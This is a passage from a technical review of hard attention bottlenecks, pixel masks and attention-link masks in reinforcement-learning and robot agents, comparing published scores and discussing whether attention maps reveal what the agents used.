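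Training this way also takes many episodes. With 256 agents playing 16 episodes each, one generation requires 4,096 episodes. Tang and colleagues' agent needed up to 1,000 generations, or about four million episodes, to reach the target score, and each episode lasted up to 1,000 steps. Nikulin and colleagues trained their Atari agents for 50 million steps. Millions of episodes are practical in simulation, where they can run in parallel on many processors, but would be impractical on a physical robot.

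### The scores, and what they were compared with

In CarRacing, the agent steers a car seen from above around a randomly generated track. It gains 1,000 points in total for visiting every tile of the track and loses 0.1 per step, so a full lap in 860 steps scores 914. In DoomTakeCover, the agent dodges fireballs by moving left or right and gains one point per step survived, up to 2,100.

| Agent | Parameters | CarRacing | DoomTakeCover |
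|---|---|---|---|
| AttentionAgent | 3,667 | 914 ± 15 | 1,125 ± 589 |
| World model | 4,733,485 | 906 ± 21 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| Genetic algorithm | 4,733,485 | 903 ± 73 | not reported |
| PPO | 445,955 | 865 ± 159 | not reported |
| Score that counts as solved | | 900 | 750 |

The world model is an agent that learns to compress frames and predict later ones, and acts on the compressed version. The genetic algorithm trains the same network as a whole. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) is a widely used gradient-based training method. AttentionAgent has a thousand times fewer parameters than the world model, as is often claimed, but about 120 times fewer than the network trained with PPO.

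The figures after the ± sign are standard deviations over 100 test episodes. In DoomTakeCover, the two agents differ by 33 points, with a standard error of about 80 points, so neither is measurably better. In CarRacing, the 8-point lead over the world model is about three standard errors. However, the deviations don't include variation between training runs, and a second run of either method could easily shift the result by more than 8 points.

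The PPO figure is a weak reference for how well an unrestricted policy would do. According to the online version of *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, it comes from the better of two implementations that Tang and colleagues found on forums and code-sharing sites, both trained with an altered reward. The scores show that ten coordinates are enough for these two games. They don't measure how much the bottleneck reduces performance, because no baseline in the table differs from AttentionAgent only in the bottleneck.

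### Changed scenery

Tang and colleagues then tested the trained agents on altered games without retraining them. In CarRacing they shifted the colours of the road and the grass, covered both sides of the screen with black bars, or added a red blob at a fixed place relative to the car. They reran the baselines, so the scores in the first column differ slightly from the published ones.

| Agent | Original | Colours | Side bars | Blob |
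|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttentionAgent | 914 ± 15 | 866 ± 112 | 900 ± 35 | 898 ± 53 |
| World model | 901 ± 37 | 655 ± 353 | 166 ± 137 | 446 ± 299 |
| Genetic algorithm | 859 ± 79 | 442 ± 362 | 675 ± 254 | 833 ± 135 |
| PPO | 865 ± 159 | 505 ± 464 | 615 ± 217 | 855 ± 172 |

In DoomTakeCover, AttentionAgent scored 934 with higher walls, 1,120 with a different floor and 1,035 with a block of text hovering in view. The world model, the only baseline for this game, scored 959 without these changes and between 218 and 243 with them.

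The bottleneck explains these results well. A black bar gets few votes, so no information about it reaches the controller, whereas the world model compresses the entire frame and passes on a distorted description. But PPO, which has no bottleneck, lost only 10 points to the blob, so this test is weak evidence for attention. Tang and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose changes that suit attention-based methods. They did not change the important objects, and they expect that doing so could hurt their agent at least as much as the others.

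The agent did badly in two further tests. In one, a second lane of a different colour was drawn beside the real one, and the agent selected patches on the false lane and crossed over to drive in it. The selector has no information about position, so it can't discount a lane for being in the wrong place. The controller can't correct the mistake either, because it receives only coordinates, which look like those of any road edge.

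When they replaced the grass with a video of a cat, the selected patches moved to the cat and the car stopped. Tang and Ha (2021), in *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer*, later tested the agent on four replacement backgrounds, and its score fell from 901 to between −56 and −107. Standing still for a whole episode earns −100, so the agent hardly drove at all. The score falls this far because the number of patches is fixed, and ten unfamiliar patches with high votes are enough to push the road out of the controller's input. This failure is at least visible in the map.

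Tang and Ha reduced the problem by placing another learned layer before the vote. The score on the original track dropped to 801, but on the new backgrounds it rose to between 171 and 661. A simpler addition, which randomises the input during training, scored 885 on the original track and 709 and 656 on two of the backgrounds, but only 122 and −51 on the others. The learned layer makes the map less reliable because it mixes all the patches into 1,024 codes, and the vote then selects ten codes instead of ten places in the image. To draw a map, Tang and Ha marked the patch with the largest weight in each code, which brings back the uncertainty of soft attention.

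### Positions without content

Tang and colleagues were surprised that an agent can drive on coordinates alone. They attribute this to the selector and the controller evolving together. If the selector always picks road edges, the controller can treat every coordinate as the position of a road edge. When they sampled patches by number of votes, the patches with the most votes showed the red and white markers at the turns, or fireballs, and those with the fewest were nearly blank.

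Discarding the content of the patches means that the controller cannot respond to the colour or texture inside them, and that no wide receptive field can bring in information from elsewhere. The second premise of the argument for built-in maps, that content is local, therefore holds trivially.

The third premise, that the choice of location is not itself a message, is false for this design because the controller receives nothing except that choice. If a warning lamp turns from green to red without moving, and the selector picks it both times, the controller receives the same coordinates and can't tell the difference. The agent can brake for red only if the selector picks the lamp when it is red and something else when it is green. In that case the selector has already detected the danger and is using its choice of patch to signal it to the controller, which leaves the agent open to encoding.

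The coordinates are ranked by votes, so their order can also carry meaning. Because the agent has to choose ten patches in every frame, it may select some for reasons other than their content. In DoomTakeCover, it regularly selected the player's portrait in the panel at the bottom of the screen. Tang and colleagues suspect that the controller used this fixed point to judge its distance from the fireballs. Someone who took every bright patch as a reason for the action would misinterpret the portrait.

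### Regions instead of patches

A square window often cuts an object into several pieces. In *Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects*, Pinto and Tavares (2025) let the agent select whole regions of similar colour, which they call proto-objects. A small trained layer adjusts the colours, and the agent reduces each colour channel to one bit, leaving at most eight colours. Every connected area of one colour becomes a proto-object, which the agent describes with 11 numbers, such as its colour, centre, area and proportions. A frame then has about 11 to 13 candidates instead of 529. The agent picks one and passes the coordinates of its centre of mass to an LSTM of the same size as before.

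This agent has 1,406 parameters, 62% fewer than AttentionAgent. For the comparison, Pinto and Tavares retrained AttentionAgent with half as many candidates, half as many generations and half as many episodes per candidate, so it had an eighth as many training episodes in total as the original. They report 95% confidence intervals over 400 test episodes.

| Agent | Parameters | CarRacing | DoomTakeCover | Training time |
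|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten patches, retrained | 3,667 | 889 ± 6 | 959 ± 59 | 97 h and 85.5 h |
| One proto-object | 1,406 | 910 ± 1 | 931 ± 57 | 36.5 h and 33 h |
| Ten proto-objects | 2,671 | not reported | 1,193 ± 75 | 55 h |

The agent with one proto-object trained about 2.6 times faster than the patch agent, even though the patch agent used a graphics processor. In CarRacing, the one-proto-object agent beat the retrained patch agent but fell short of the 914 that the original patch agent scored with its full training budget. In DoomTakeCover, the difference between the one-proto-object agent and the retrained patch agent was within the noise. A larger version with ten proto-objects clearly beat the patch agent there, but it has only 27% fewer parameters than the patch agent and trained only 1.6 times faster.

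When the small agent plays Doom, it ignores the fireballs, follows the monster furthest to the right, and moves back and forth in a steady rhythm. Constant movement is a good defence because the monsters aim at the player's current position. Pinto and Tavares suggest that the patch agent, which has a similar score, may do the same and not use the fireball coordinates it selects, but nobody has tested this. If they are right, the bright patches on the fireballs look convincing but have little to do with how the agent survives.

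A large region also makes the map less local. In CarRacing, the agent selects the smaller area of grass, whose centre of mass depends on its whole outline, including the curve of the road beside it. A single pair of coordinates can therefore summarise the shape of much of the scene.

### Harder environments

Both games are easy by current standards, and attempts with richer scenes have had mixed results. In *CR-Eyes*, Lorenz, Konzack and colleagues (2026) trained an Atari agent that looks at one cell of a 5 by 5 grid per step and acts on the last four cells it saw. It scored 495 in Asterix, 20 in Seaquest and 5,112 in H.E.R.O., compared with 6,012, 5,286 and 19,950 for DQN with a full view. The bottleneck may not account for the whole gap, because Lorenz and colleagues wanted human-like behaviour more than high scores, penalised long eye movements, and trained the agent for only three million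 steps. The agent learned where to look and how to act together, using the method from Shang and Ryoo's *Active Vision Reinforcement Learning under Limited Visual Observability* (2023), which adds a reward for understanding how the agent's actions relate to what it sees.

Their results also show that summary maps can mislead. Early in the game, the agent's summary map closely resembled that of human players, but the agent looked at things in a different order. In one Asterix scene, it watched an empty part of the screen while its character was in the top left corner.

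Results with robots have been better. *EyeRobot 2.0* (Hari, Kerr and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a gaze selector for a two-armed robot, whose grippers follow a policy learned by imitation. The selector chooses an object to look at, and receives more reward the more accurately the gripper policy then predicts the demonstrated movement. Over seven physical tasks, success rose from 27% with a fixed stereo view to 67% with the selector. For capping a marker and packing it away, it rose from 4% to 68%. With distracting objects on the table, the robot's first grasp of a wrench succeeded in 20 of 25 trials with the selector, against 3 with the fixed view. Even with the selector, the robot completed the whole task in only 5 trials.

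This robot does not have a strict bottleneck, however, because it sees the centre of its gaze sharply but still sees the surroundings at low resolution. Part of the gain also comes from expressing the movements relative to the point of gaze. When Hari and colleagues stopped doing this in simulation, the advantage vanished. The robot also sometimes looked at a pencil pouch that stays in roughly the same place, apparently using it as an anchor, much as the Doom agent did with the portrait. In *Look, Focus, Act* (2025), robots that followed recorded human gaze also matched or beat policies with a uniformly sharp view and coped better with distractors, but they remained sensitive to changes in lighting.

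A blurred background can contribute more to performance than it seems to. *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* (2026) notes that in Foveater, an earlier classifier, the low-resolution surroundings contributed most to accuracy, which made it hard to tell how much the choice of gaze mattered. A builder who keeps such a background should test the agent with the background alone. Otherwise, they may credit the selected patches for decisions that depend on the background.

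### What a builder has to decide

**Patch size.** Small patches give a precise map, but the voting matrix grows with the square of the number of patches. Moving the 7 by 7 window in steps of 1 pixel instead of 4 would produce 8,100 patches and a matrix of about 66 million weights. Patches also have to be large enough to be recognisable. In their 2021 agent, Tang and Ha found that patches of 6 by 6 pixels worked well, patches of 4 by 4 worked to some extent, and single pixels failed.

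**Number of patches.** An agent that selects too few patches misses things when several matter at once. Pinto and Tavares explain the weaker Doom score of their one-object agent this way, but they also changed other settings, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Tang and colleagues report scores for different numbers of patches only for an agent trained on a background of noise, which did better with more patches. Each additional patch makes the map less selective, and an agent with a fixed number must select that many even when only two things in the frame are relevant.

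**What to pass on.** Besides each patch's coordinates, Tang and colleagues suggest passing on its colour histogram or the output of a convolutional network centred on it. Either would let the controller distinguish a red lamp from a green one. But every number that enters the 16-unit LSTM needs 64 weights, so a histogram with 8 bins for each of ten patches would add 5,120 parameters, more than the whole agent has now. A convolutional network with a wide receptive field would let in information from around each patch, undoing the restriction to selected patches. *SegDAC* (Brown and Berseth, 2025) passes on both content and position, for objects that a segmentation model finds from text descriptions. On eight simulated robot tasks with altered visuals, its agent improved on earlier methods by 15% at the easiest level of change and 88% at the hardest. The text descriptions partly determine which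 objects are selected, and a designer can read and check them.

**Evolution or gradients.** Evolution works with any rule for selecting patches, but it needs a small network and millions of episodes. It can also get stuck. Pinto and Tavares observed that once the controller has adapted to one way of selecting patches, almost any change to the selector makes the agent worse at first, so better strategies are eliminated early.

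One way to keep gradients is to select the top few items and then weight them softly, as *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does for objects. The items left out have a weight of exactly zero, and the gradient can still adjust the weights of the rest. Alternatively, one can draw the selection at random and train the selector with REINFORCE or a similar rule. Rammohan, Yassin and colleagues (2026), in *LookThere! Sparse Vision by Reinforced Selection*, made this work for image recognition with as little as 0.2% of the high-resolution patches, plus a summary of a low-resolution view. They draw 8 or 16 selections per image and compare each one's reward with the group's average, which reduces the noise. On a test with billiard balls, this reached 96.1% accuracy, compared with 95.7% for plain REINFORCE averaged over as many draws.

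Two of their precautions should carry over to agents. They first train the network that reads the patches on complete images, so that its feedback is useful when selection begins. They also reward the selector for using few patches only when the answer is correct, since otherwise it may learn to drop patches before it has learned the task. Comparing a group of selections is harder to transfer. In image classification, 16 selections from one image can be scored immediately. In a game, the effect of a selection may appear a hundred steps later, and trying 16 selections from the same moment requires a simulator that can return to that moment each time.

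## Masking the input or the attention links: how to build it and what it costs

A mask doesn't change the shape of the image or the network, so a designer can add one to an existing agent with few other changes. It can apply to the pixels before they reach the agent's main network. Either a small network trained with the agent or a separate object detector produces this kind of mask. A mask can also apply to the links inside an attention network through which one image location influences another. In the tests so far, masks seldom lowered the score under training conditions and often raised it when the scenery changed. The clearest losses came when a mask removed something that mattered later.

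### A pixel mask that learns with the agent

Grooten, Tomilin and colleagues (2023), in *MaDi*, put a small network called the Masker in front of an ordinary agent. It has three convolutional layers with filters 3 pixels wide. The last layer applies the sigmoid function,

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)),

which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The Masker produces one such number per pixel, and the agent multiplies the pixel's red, green and blue values by it. A pixel with a brightness of 200 and a mask value of 0.05 reaches the rest of the agent with a brightness of 10. The agent receives three frames at a time, but the Masker processes each frame separately, so it can't use movement to tell an object from the background. It adds about 10,000 parameters, or 0.2%.

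The Masker has no training objective of its own. The agent consists of an actor, which chooses the action, and a critic, which estimates the total future reward of an action in the present situation. Training corrects the critic when its estimate differs from the reward just received plus the estimate for the next step, and the same correction adjusts the Masker. If the Masker hides the pole that the agent has to balance, the critic's estimates get worse, and the correction makes the pole visible again. The actor's training does not adjust the Masker, so bright pixels mark what helps to predict reward, which may not be what decides the action. The score display in an Atari game, for example, may be bright because it helps to predict reward, even if it has no effect on the action.

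This setup alone does not teach the Masker to hide the background, because a background that never changes does not disturb the critic's estimates. Grooten and colleagues therefore add copies of the training frames, each blended half and half with a random photograph. The same situation then appears with different backgrounds but has the same correct estimate, so darkening the background keeps the critic's estimates steady.

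They tested the agent on six simulated control tasks, such as walking and balancing a pole, where the maximum score is 1,000. They trained it on plain backgrounds for 500,000 steps, with five random seeds. In the harder test, they replaced the background with videos and removed the floor.

| Agent | Blended photographs | Mask | Plain background | Video background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | no | no | 642 | 175 |
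| SAC with mask | no | yes | not reported | 183 |
| SVEA | yes | no | 875 | 481 |
| MaDi | yes | yes | 865 | 664 |

SAC (Soft Actor-Critic) is a standard training method, and SVEA adds the blended photographs to it. MaDi is SVEA with the Masker in front, so comparing the two nearly isolates the mask's effect. On plain backgrounds, MaDi scores 10 points lower than SVEA, and the loss is not clearly larger than the noise in any single task. MaDi scores 26 points lower than the best unmasked method on plain backgrounds, which uses only small shifts of the image and scored 891. On video backgrounds, the mask adds 183 points if training includes the photographs, but only 8 without them. The gain also varies by task. The score for catching a ball in a cup rose from 327 to 758, while the score for walking fell from 526 to 504.

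Grooten and colleagues also trained a real robot arm to point the camera on its tip at a red circle on a monitor. Near the end of each episode, the masked agent earned 1.95 points per step and SVEA earned 1.18. With videos playing behind the circle, they earned 0.74 and 0.47. SVEA's result on the plain screen has a standard error of 0.37, which makes the masked agent's lead there less certain. In another test, the researchers disturbed the training images with random filters instead of photographs. The masks looked clearer but the scores were slightly lower, so a clearer mask is not a sign of a better agent.

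A dark area excludes information less strictly here than an unselected patch does. The sigmoid never reaches zero, and later layers can amplify a dim pixel. Grooten and colleagues tried masks of exactly 0 or 1 and found them harder to train. Even a mask value of 0 only turns the pixel black, and the agent can still see the outline of the black area, so the shape of the mask can carry information.

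Grooten and colleagues define a distraction as a pixel that could take any value without changing the best action or the value of any action, and they infer that an agent can safely mask such pixels. This holds only for one pixel at a time. If a ball covers 50 pixels, changing any one of them leaves the ball where it is, so all 50 may count as distractions, but masking them all removes the ball. The Masker can still learn to keep the ball visible because the critic's errors depend on the whole mask. But an auditor can't check a finished mask by applying the definition to each pixel separately.

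### Masks that shape training only

Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues (2022), in *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning*, used masks to train the critic and then let the agent act on the whole image. For each training image, they trace the critic's estimate back through the network to find the pixels with the most influence on it. They keep roughly the top 2 to 5% and set the rest to zero. Training then adds two objectives. The first is a consistency loss,

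(Q(s, a) − Q(s ⊙ M, a))²,

where Q(s, a) is the critic's estimate for action a given image s, M is the binary map of influential pixels, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. It pushes the critic to give the same estimate with and without the remaining pixels. For the second objective, an extra part of the network has to predict M from a version of the image blended with a photograph. This encourages the network to keep information about where the important pixels are, whatever the background.

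On five control tasks, each objective helped alone, and together they helped far more when the background changed:

| Training method | Plain background | Video background |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 543 | 126 |
| With consistency loss | 781 | 362 |
| With map prediction | 940 | 375 |
| With both | 938 | 747 |

Other groups may not get gains this large. When Grooten and colleagues reran the saliency method, it scored 554 at spinning an object with a finger on video backgrounds, compared with 822 in the original paper. It still beat MaDi's 358 on that task, but MaDi averaged higher over all six tasks, 664 to 626. The saliency method also adds about 1.6 million parameters, or 25%.

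Bertoin and colleagues' method trains a more robust agent but doesn't impose a bottleneck, since the actor receives the full image. They call the agent interpretable by design because it produces a map along with each action. The map is a learned prediction of a post-hoc attribution for the critic, and areas that are dark on it may still have influenced the action.

### A mask from an object detector

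A designer who already knows that only certain objects matter can let a detector make the mask. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, did this for Atari games with a method called OCCAM. A detector draws a box around every object, and the agent receives the boxes in one of four forms:

- Object masks keep the pixels inside the boxes and blacken everything else.
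- Binary masks fill the boxes with white, so only position and size remain.
- Class masks fill each box with a shade that stands for the type of object.
- Class planes give each type of object its own black-and-white image.

In the experiments, the boxes came from OCAtari, a software library made for these games, so the results provide little evidence about what happens with an unreliable detector. Because training the agent does not change the detector, the agent cannot learn to encode information in the mask. But the mask shows every detected object, whether or not the agent uses it, so it doesn't reveal which object determined the action.

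Blüml and colleagues trained all versions with PPO for 40 million frames, using three seeds and ten test episodes per seed. The pixel agent receives the usual small grey frames. The scores are interquartile means:

| Game | Pixels | Object masks | Binary masks | Class masks | Class planes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 565 | 491 | 520 | 449 | 526 |
| Bank Heist | 1,177 | 876 | 1,330 | 1,300 | 1,274 |
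| Bowling | 67 | 66 | 63 | 69 | 63 |
| Boxing | 96 | 97 | 99 | 97 | 99 |
| Breakout | 290 | 324 | 360 | 271 | 380 |
| Freeway | 32 | 33 | 33 | 32 | 33 |
| Frostbite | 47 | 47 | 47 | 52 | 49 |
| Ms Pacman | 3,174 | 5,880 | 4,833 | 4,549 | 7,188 |
| River Raid | 7,849 | 7,939 | 8,077 | 8,160 | 7,954 |
| Space Invaders | 543 | 906 | 912 | 802 | 988 |

In Pong, every version reached the maximum of 21, and in Skiing all scored about the same. Class planes beat pixels in eight of the ten games above, although some margins are tiny and no version learned much in Frostbite. Surprisingly, every masked agent did better than the pixel agent in Ms Pacman, even though the masks remove the walls of the maze. The clearest loss was with object masks in Bank Heist. Training took two to four hours per run for most versions and six to ten hours for class planes, which need one image per type of object.

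The team then changed the games without retraining the agents:

| Change | Pixels | Object masks | Binary masks | Class masks | Class planes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, fighters recoloured | −2 | 77 | 96 | 97 | 99 |
| Breakout, redder paddle and ball | 52 | 171 | 349 | 289 | 374 |
| River Raid, new colours | 393 | 7,674 | 8,179 | 8,164 | 7,995 |
| Amidar, enemies drawn as pigs | 555 | 352 | 531 | 526 | 108 |
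| River Raid, straight river | 6,689 | 2,904 | 2,705 | 2,833 | 2,932 |
| Ms Pacman, second maze | 168 | 435 | 426 | 384 | 264 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 7 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 8 |

Masks protect well against new colours, especially masks that discard colour altogether. Class planes, which give each object type its own image, have a particular weakness that shows in Amidar. The detector probably assigns the pig enemies to a different type, so they appear in an image where the agent has never seen enemies.

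The order reverses in River Raid when the river is made straight. The player flies a jet along the river and has to stay between its banks, which the masks remove. Removing them made no difference to the score in the normal game because, as Blüml and colleagues explain, an agent can learn the river's course by playing. When the river was straightened, what the masked agents had learned no longer applied, and they lost about two thirds of their score. The straight river is not harder for an agent that can see the banks, since a DQN agent trained on pixels went from 8,987 points to 13,066. Someone inspecting the masked agent before the change would have seen a jet and its enemies, all reasonable things to attend to, and no sign that the agent was relying on a memorised river.

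Some failures after a rule change have causes other than the mask. Stopping the cars in Freeway makes the road trivial to cross, but the pixel agent failed as badly as the masked agents. C51, another pixel agent trained with a different method, still scored 33.

Masking can also remove something important from a robot's view. Qi and Yang (2026), in *RoboMP-DINOv2*, point out that hard object masks can hide an obstacle or another robot arm, and that an inaccurate mask deletes evidence. Their network instead uses masks as markers, adding a learned list of numbers to the features inside each mask and leaving the features outside it in place. With 100 demonstrations for each of seven simulated settings, this policy succeeded in 60.7% of attempts with objects in new positions and 59.7% in clutter, compared with 50.7% and 41.0% for a policy with the same pretrained vision network but no masks.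 However, marking gives up the guarantee that a bottleneck is meant to provide, because everything outside the masks can still affect the action.

Deleting content does little harm to performance when the designer knows the content is irrelevant. *Shadow* (2025) replaced the robot's own pixels with a plain silhouette, which made no significant difference to success on any task, in simulation or on real hardware. The silhouette removes only the arm's colour and texture and still shows where the arm is.

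### Masks on attention links

In an attention network for images, each location of the feature map collects content from other locations and adds it to its own. Because several of these layers are stacked, content can also pass from one location to another through a third. *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues, 2026) masks the links between locations instead of the pixels.

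Their agent first runs the image through a convolutional network and adds position numbers to each location. In every attention layer it then draws a value of 0 or 1 for each link:

Mᵢⱼ = 1 with probability σ(qᵢ · kⱼ + β), otherwise 0.

Here qᵢ and kⱼ are vectors that the network computes from the contents of locations i and j. They are separate from the vectors that set the ordinary attention weights. The bias β determines how many links are open when training starts. With β = 2, a link stays open with probability σ(3), about 0.95, if the inner product of qᵢ and kⱼ is 1, and with probability σ(−2), about 0.12, if it is −4. A closed link has an attention weight of exactly zero.

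The agent uses a method called Gumbel-softmax to train the masks together with the rest of the network, without REINFORCE, even though the masks are drawn at random. The agent acts on the drawn zeros and ones, but training calculates the gradient as if the draw were a smooth function of the probabilities.

To measure how much gets through several layers, Horsch and colleagues count paths, following an earlier method for world models. For two layers with masks M₁ and M₂, the path matrix is

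A = (M₂ + I)(M₁ + I).

The identity matrix I represents the direct connection that carries each location's content from one layer to the next. A last attention step with its own mask combines all locations into one output, which the agent uses to pick the action. Multiplying that mask by A gives the number of open paths from each input location to the output.

A two-layer network might have three locations, which contain a ball, the player and a wall. If the only open link in each layer runs from the ball to the player, and the last step reads only the player's location, the ball has two paths to the output, because its content can move to the player's location in either layer. The player has one path and the wall has none. With every link open there would be 48 paths, so this network uses 3/48, or about 6%.

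Training adds a loss that sets the permitted fraction of paths, α:

(α − open paths / maximum number of paths)².

At α = 1 the loss favours leaving every link open, and at α = 0 it favours blocking all information from the image. The main experiments use α = 0.05. The loss penalises too few open paths as well as too many, so it pushes the agent towards keeping 5% open even when fewer would be enough.

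An agent can use a small fraction of the possible paths and still see every location. On a grid of 64 locations with two attention layers, there are at most 64 × 65² = 270,400 paths. An agent that closed every link between locations but let the last step read all 64 directly would use only 64 paths, or 0.02%. The loss limits how much the network combines the contents of different locations more directly than it limits what the agent sees. A builder who wants a readable map should therefore also count the locations that have at least one path.

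Locations without paths are excluded more strictly than in soft attention, but not completely. Neighbouring receptive fields can overlap. The agent also has to use the content of both locations to set the probability of a link between them, so the content of a location without paths can still affect which other links are open.

### What sparse links gained on new levels

Horsch and colleagues trained agents on 200 levels of each of ten Procgen games for 25 million steps, with ten seeds, and tested them on 100 levels that the agents had not seen. All agents used PPO with the same settings and the same convolutional layers. The CNN baseline has no attention, the dense agent has attention with all links open, and the pixel-mask agent adds a mask like MaDi's to the dense agent. These are the mean scores on the new levels:

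| Game | CNN | Dense attention | Pixel mask | Sparse links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 2.35 | 11.32 | 11.96 | 21.61 |
| Chaser | 6.12 | 2.71 | 2.25 | 8.73 |
| Climber | 5.01 | 5.71 | 5.54 | 6.76 |
| CoinRun | 8.92 | 8.42 | 8.21 | 8.84 |
| Dodgeball | 2.19 | 3.85 | 4.86 | 10.95 |
| FruitBot | 27.68 | 30.07 | 29.61 | 30.74 |
| Heist | 1.98 | 2.62 | 2.74 | 4.12 |
| Leaper | 3.71 | 8.88 | 8.39 | 9.11 |
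| Maze | 4.69 | 4.88 | 4.49 | 5.41 |
| StarPilot | 42.56 | 36.69 | 38.43 | 46.38 |

The sparse agent has the highest score in every game except CoinRun, where it is behind the CNN by less than the standard error. In Dodgeball it scores nearly three times as much as the dense agent. In Maze it gains about half a point, not much more than the noise. The pixel mask helps the dense agent in four games and hurts it in six.

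Much of the sparse agent's advantage already appeared on the training levels. In Dodgeball, the sparse agent scored 13.24 on them, the pixel-mask agent 6.81, the CNN 6.90 and the dense agent 5.33. On new levels, the sparse agent lost 17% of its score, the dense agent 28% and the CNN 68%. Sparse links therefore helped the agent both learn the game and generalize to new levels. In Maze, they mainly helped it learn. The sparse agent scored 9.77 on the training mazes and lost 45% of that score on new ones, while the dense agent scored 5.78 and lost 16%.

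Dense attention is also a weak baseline. On the training levels, it scored below the plain CNN in seven of the ten games, and Horsch and colleagues acknowledge that tuning the settings for each game could bring the baselines closer. The comparison shows that this bottleneck did not lower this network's score, but a well-tuned unrestricted policy might still do better.

The team also varied α in each game. In Dodgeball, where the agent mostly reacts to what is near it, every degree of sparsity they tried improved the score on new levels. Sparsity made much less difference in Maze, where the route depends on walls all over the screen, so there is little to remove. They expect the score to fall once α is so small that the agent loses information it needs. A wide range of values worked, but nobody has a method for predicting the best one. For a new task, the designer has to try several and check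 each on levels kept out of training.

### Whether a pixel mask fails on new images

Horsch and colleagues explain the pixel mask's weak results by arguing that a mask can help an agent on new images only if the network that computes the mask also works on new images. If that network takes in the whole image, a change anywhere on the screen can alter the mask everywhere. An unfamiliar background could therefore make the mask hide an enemy that the agent would otherwise have handled correctly. A link mask in the first attention layer depends only on the two locations it connects, so the link between the player and an enemy stays the same as long as those two look the same. Later layers work with content that earlier layers have combined, but if most of the earlier links are closed, that content still comes from few places.

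This applies to any mask computed from the whole image, but not to MaDi's Masker, which computes each mask value from a patch of 7 by 7 pixels. It has three layers of filters 3 pixels wide with a stride of 1, so its receptive field is 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7 pixels wide. A change outside that patch can't affect the mask value. Such a mask can still fail on an unfamiliar texture, but so can the features used to compute a link mask.

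Two differences in training may explain the gap at least as well. In the experiments of Grooten and colleagues, the mask added almost nothing without blended photographs, and Horsch and colleagues do not mention using such photographs for the pixel-mask agent. That agent also had no counterpart to the path loss, so nothing directly trained it to hide anything. A fairer test would train the pixel mask with varied backgrounds and a loss that sets the fraction of visible pixels.

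Horsch and colleagues also show attention maps from Dodgeball, though only as single examples. On a new level, the sparse agent attends to the area it is facing, while the pixel-mask agent attends to places with no obvious meaning.

### Masks in robot policies

Most recent masks for robots belong to policies that learn by imitation. Parekh, Culbertson and Losey (2026), in *TransMASK*, use one that never changes once training is over. The policy first describes the scene as a list of numbers s, which includes the position of the robot's arm, the corners of a box around each object, and features from a vision network. It then acts on

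z = Ms,

where M is a learned square matrix. Because of a softmax over each row, giving more weight to one feature leaves less for the others. Training uses only the usual imitation objective. Because M is the same in every situation, it cannot signal anything about the present one, which rules out encoding by the mask. For the same reason it shows what the policy relies on in general, but not what decided a particular action.

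Parekh and colleagues tested this on three simulated tasks and three with a real arm, against a policy that receives the same s without a mask. The masked policy succeeded more often, both in the familiar scene and with a different table or lighting. The size of the gain is less clear, because the abstract gives at least 30% over the baselines in changed scenes and the introduction gives about 9%. Two of the baselines had an advantage because their training data included the changed scene.

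In the simulated tasks with new lighting and tables, every policy still lost at least 45% of its performance. Parekh and colleagues attribute the masked policy's loss to small weights left on the features from the vision network. Suppose a row of M gives 0.98 to the block's position and 0.01 to a brightness feature. If new lighting raises that feature from 1 to 50, z changes by about 0.5, which may be as much as when the block really moves. An area that is nearly black on a map of these weights can therefore still have a large effect when conditions change. Parekh and colleagues also warn that with few demonstrations, the mask may keep an irrelevant feature that happens to correlate with the actions.

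Larger robot policies use hard masks mainly to save computation. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces robot movements. It divides the images into patches and represents each patch as a token, a list of numbers that a language model can process. *The Better You Learn, The Smarter You Prune* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains such a model to select which image tokens to keep. The model combines each image token with the instruction to form a query, then selects the one token that best matches each query. It drops the rest, so the number of tokens it keeps varies with the scene. As in the link masks, Gumbel-softmax makes the selection trainable.

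On LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, this model succeeded in 97.4% of attempts while keeping roughly 64 to 90 tokens, compared with 94.8% for the same model without selection. Selection also reduced computation by 59%. Some of the gain of 2.6 percentage points may come from extra training, because Jiang and colleagues started from the finished model and trained it for another 40,000 steps, and they do not report doing the same for the unpruned model. Five earlier pruning methods, applied to an older model, all lowered its success rate, from 76.5% to between 64.7% and 74.9%.

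The drop in performance depends on how many tokens the model keeps. *APS-VLA* (2026) starts from a model with 512 image tokens. With 128 tokens, the model succeeded in 95.75% of attempts, 1.25 percentage points below the unpruned model. With 64 tokens, the success rate fell to 93.92%, while the time per decision fell only from 68.75 to 66.21 milliseconds.

Randomly masking training images may bring some of the same benefits without a bottleneck. In *MaskVLA* (2026), a robot policy trained on images with random patches missing succeeded in 75% of attempts with changing lights and distracting objects, 20 percentage points more than the model it started from. Builders who credit a learned mask with better performance in new scenes should therefore also compare it with random masking.

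The tokens that a pruned model keeps are also a poor guide to what it used. In the model of Jiang and colleagues, the vision network combines information from the whole image before the model selects tokens, and the model always keeps one extra token that summarises the image. Information about a dropped patch can therefore still reach the part of the model that chooses the action.

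## Checking whether the attention map shows what the agent used

Anyone with access to a trained agent can test its attention map without retraining the agent. The first two checks below start from a description of the network, and the other three require running the agent. The order matters because a path around the bottleneck or a very wide receptive field changes what the later results mean.

Most of the checks involve changing something and recording whether the agent acts differently. The game score can miss a difference, because an agent can change many of its actions and still score about the same. A more sensitive measure is the total variation distance, which Jain and Wallace used for text classifiers. For an agent, it is half the sum of the absolute differences between the action probabilities before and after the change. If the probabilities of left, right and fire go from 0.7,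 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the distance is 0.2.

### Trace the paths around the bottleneck

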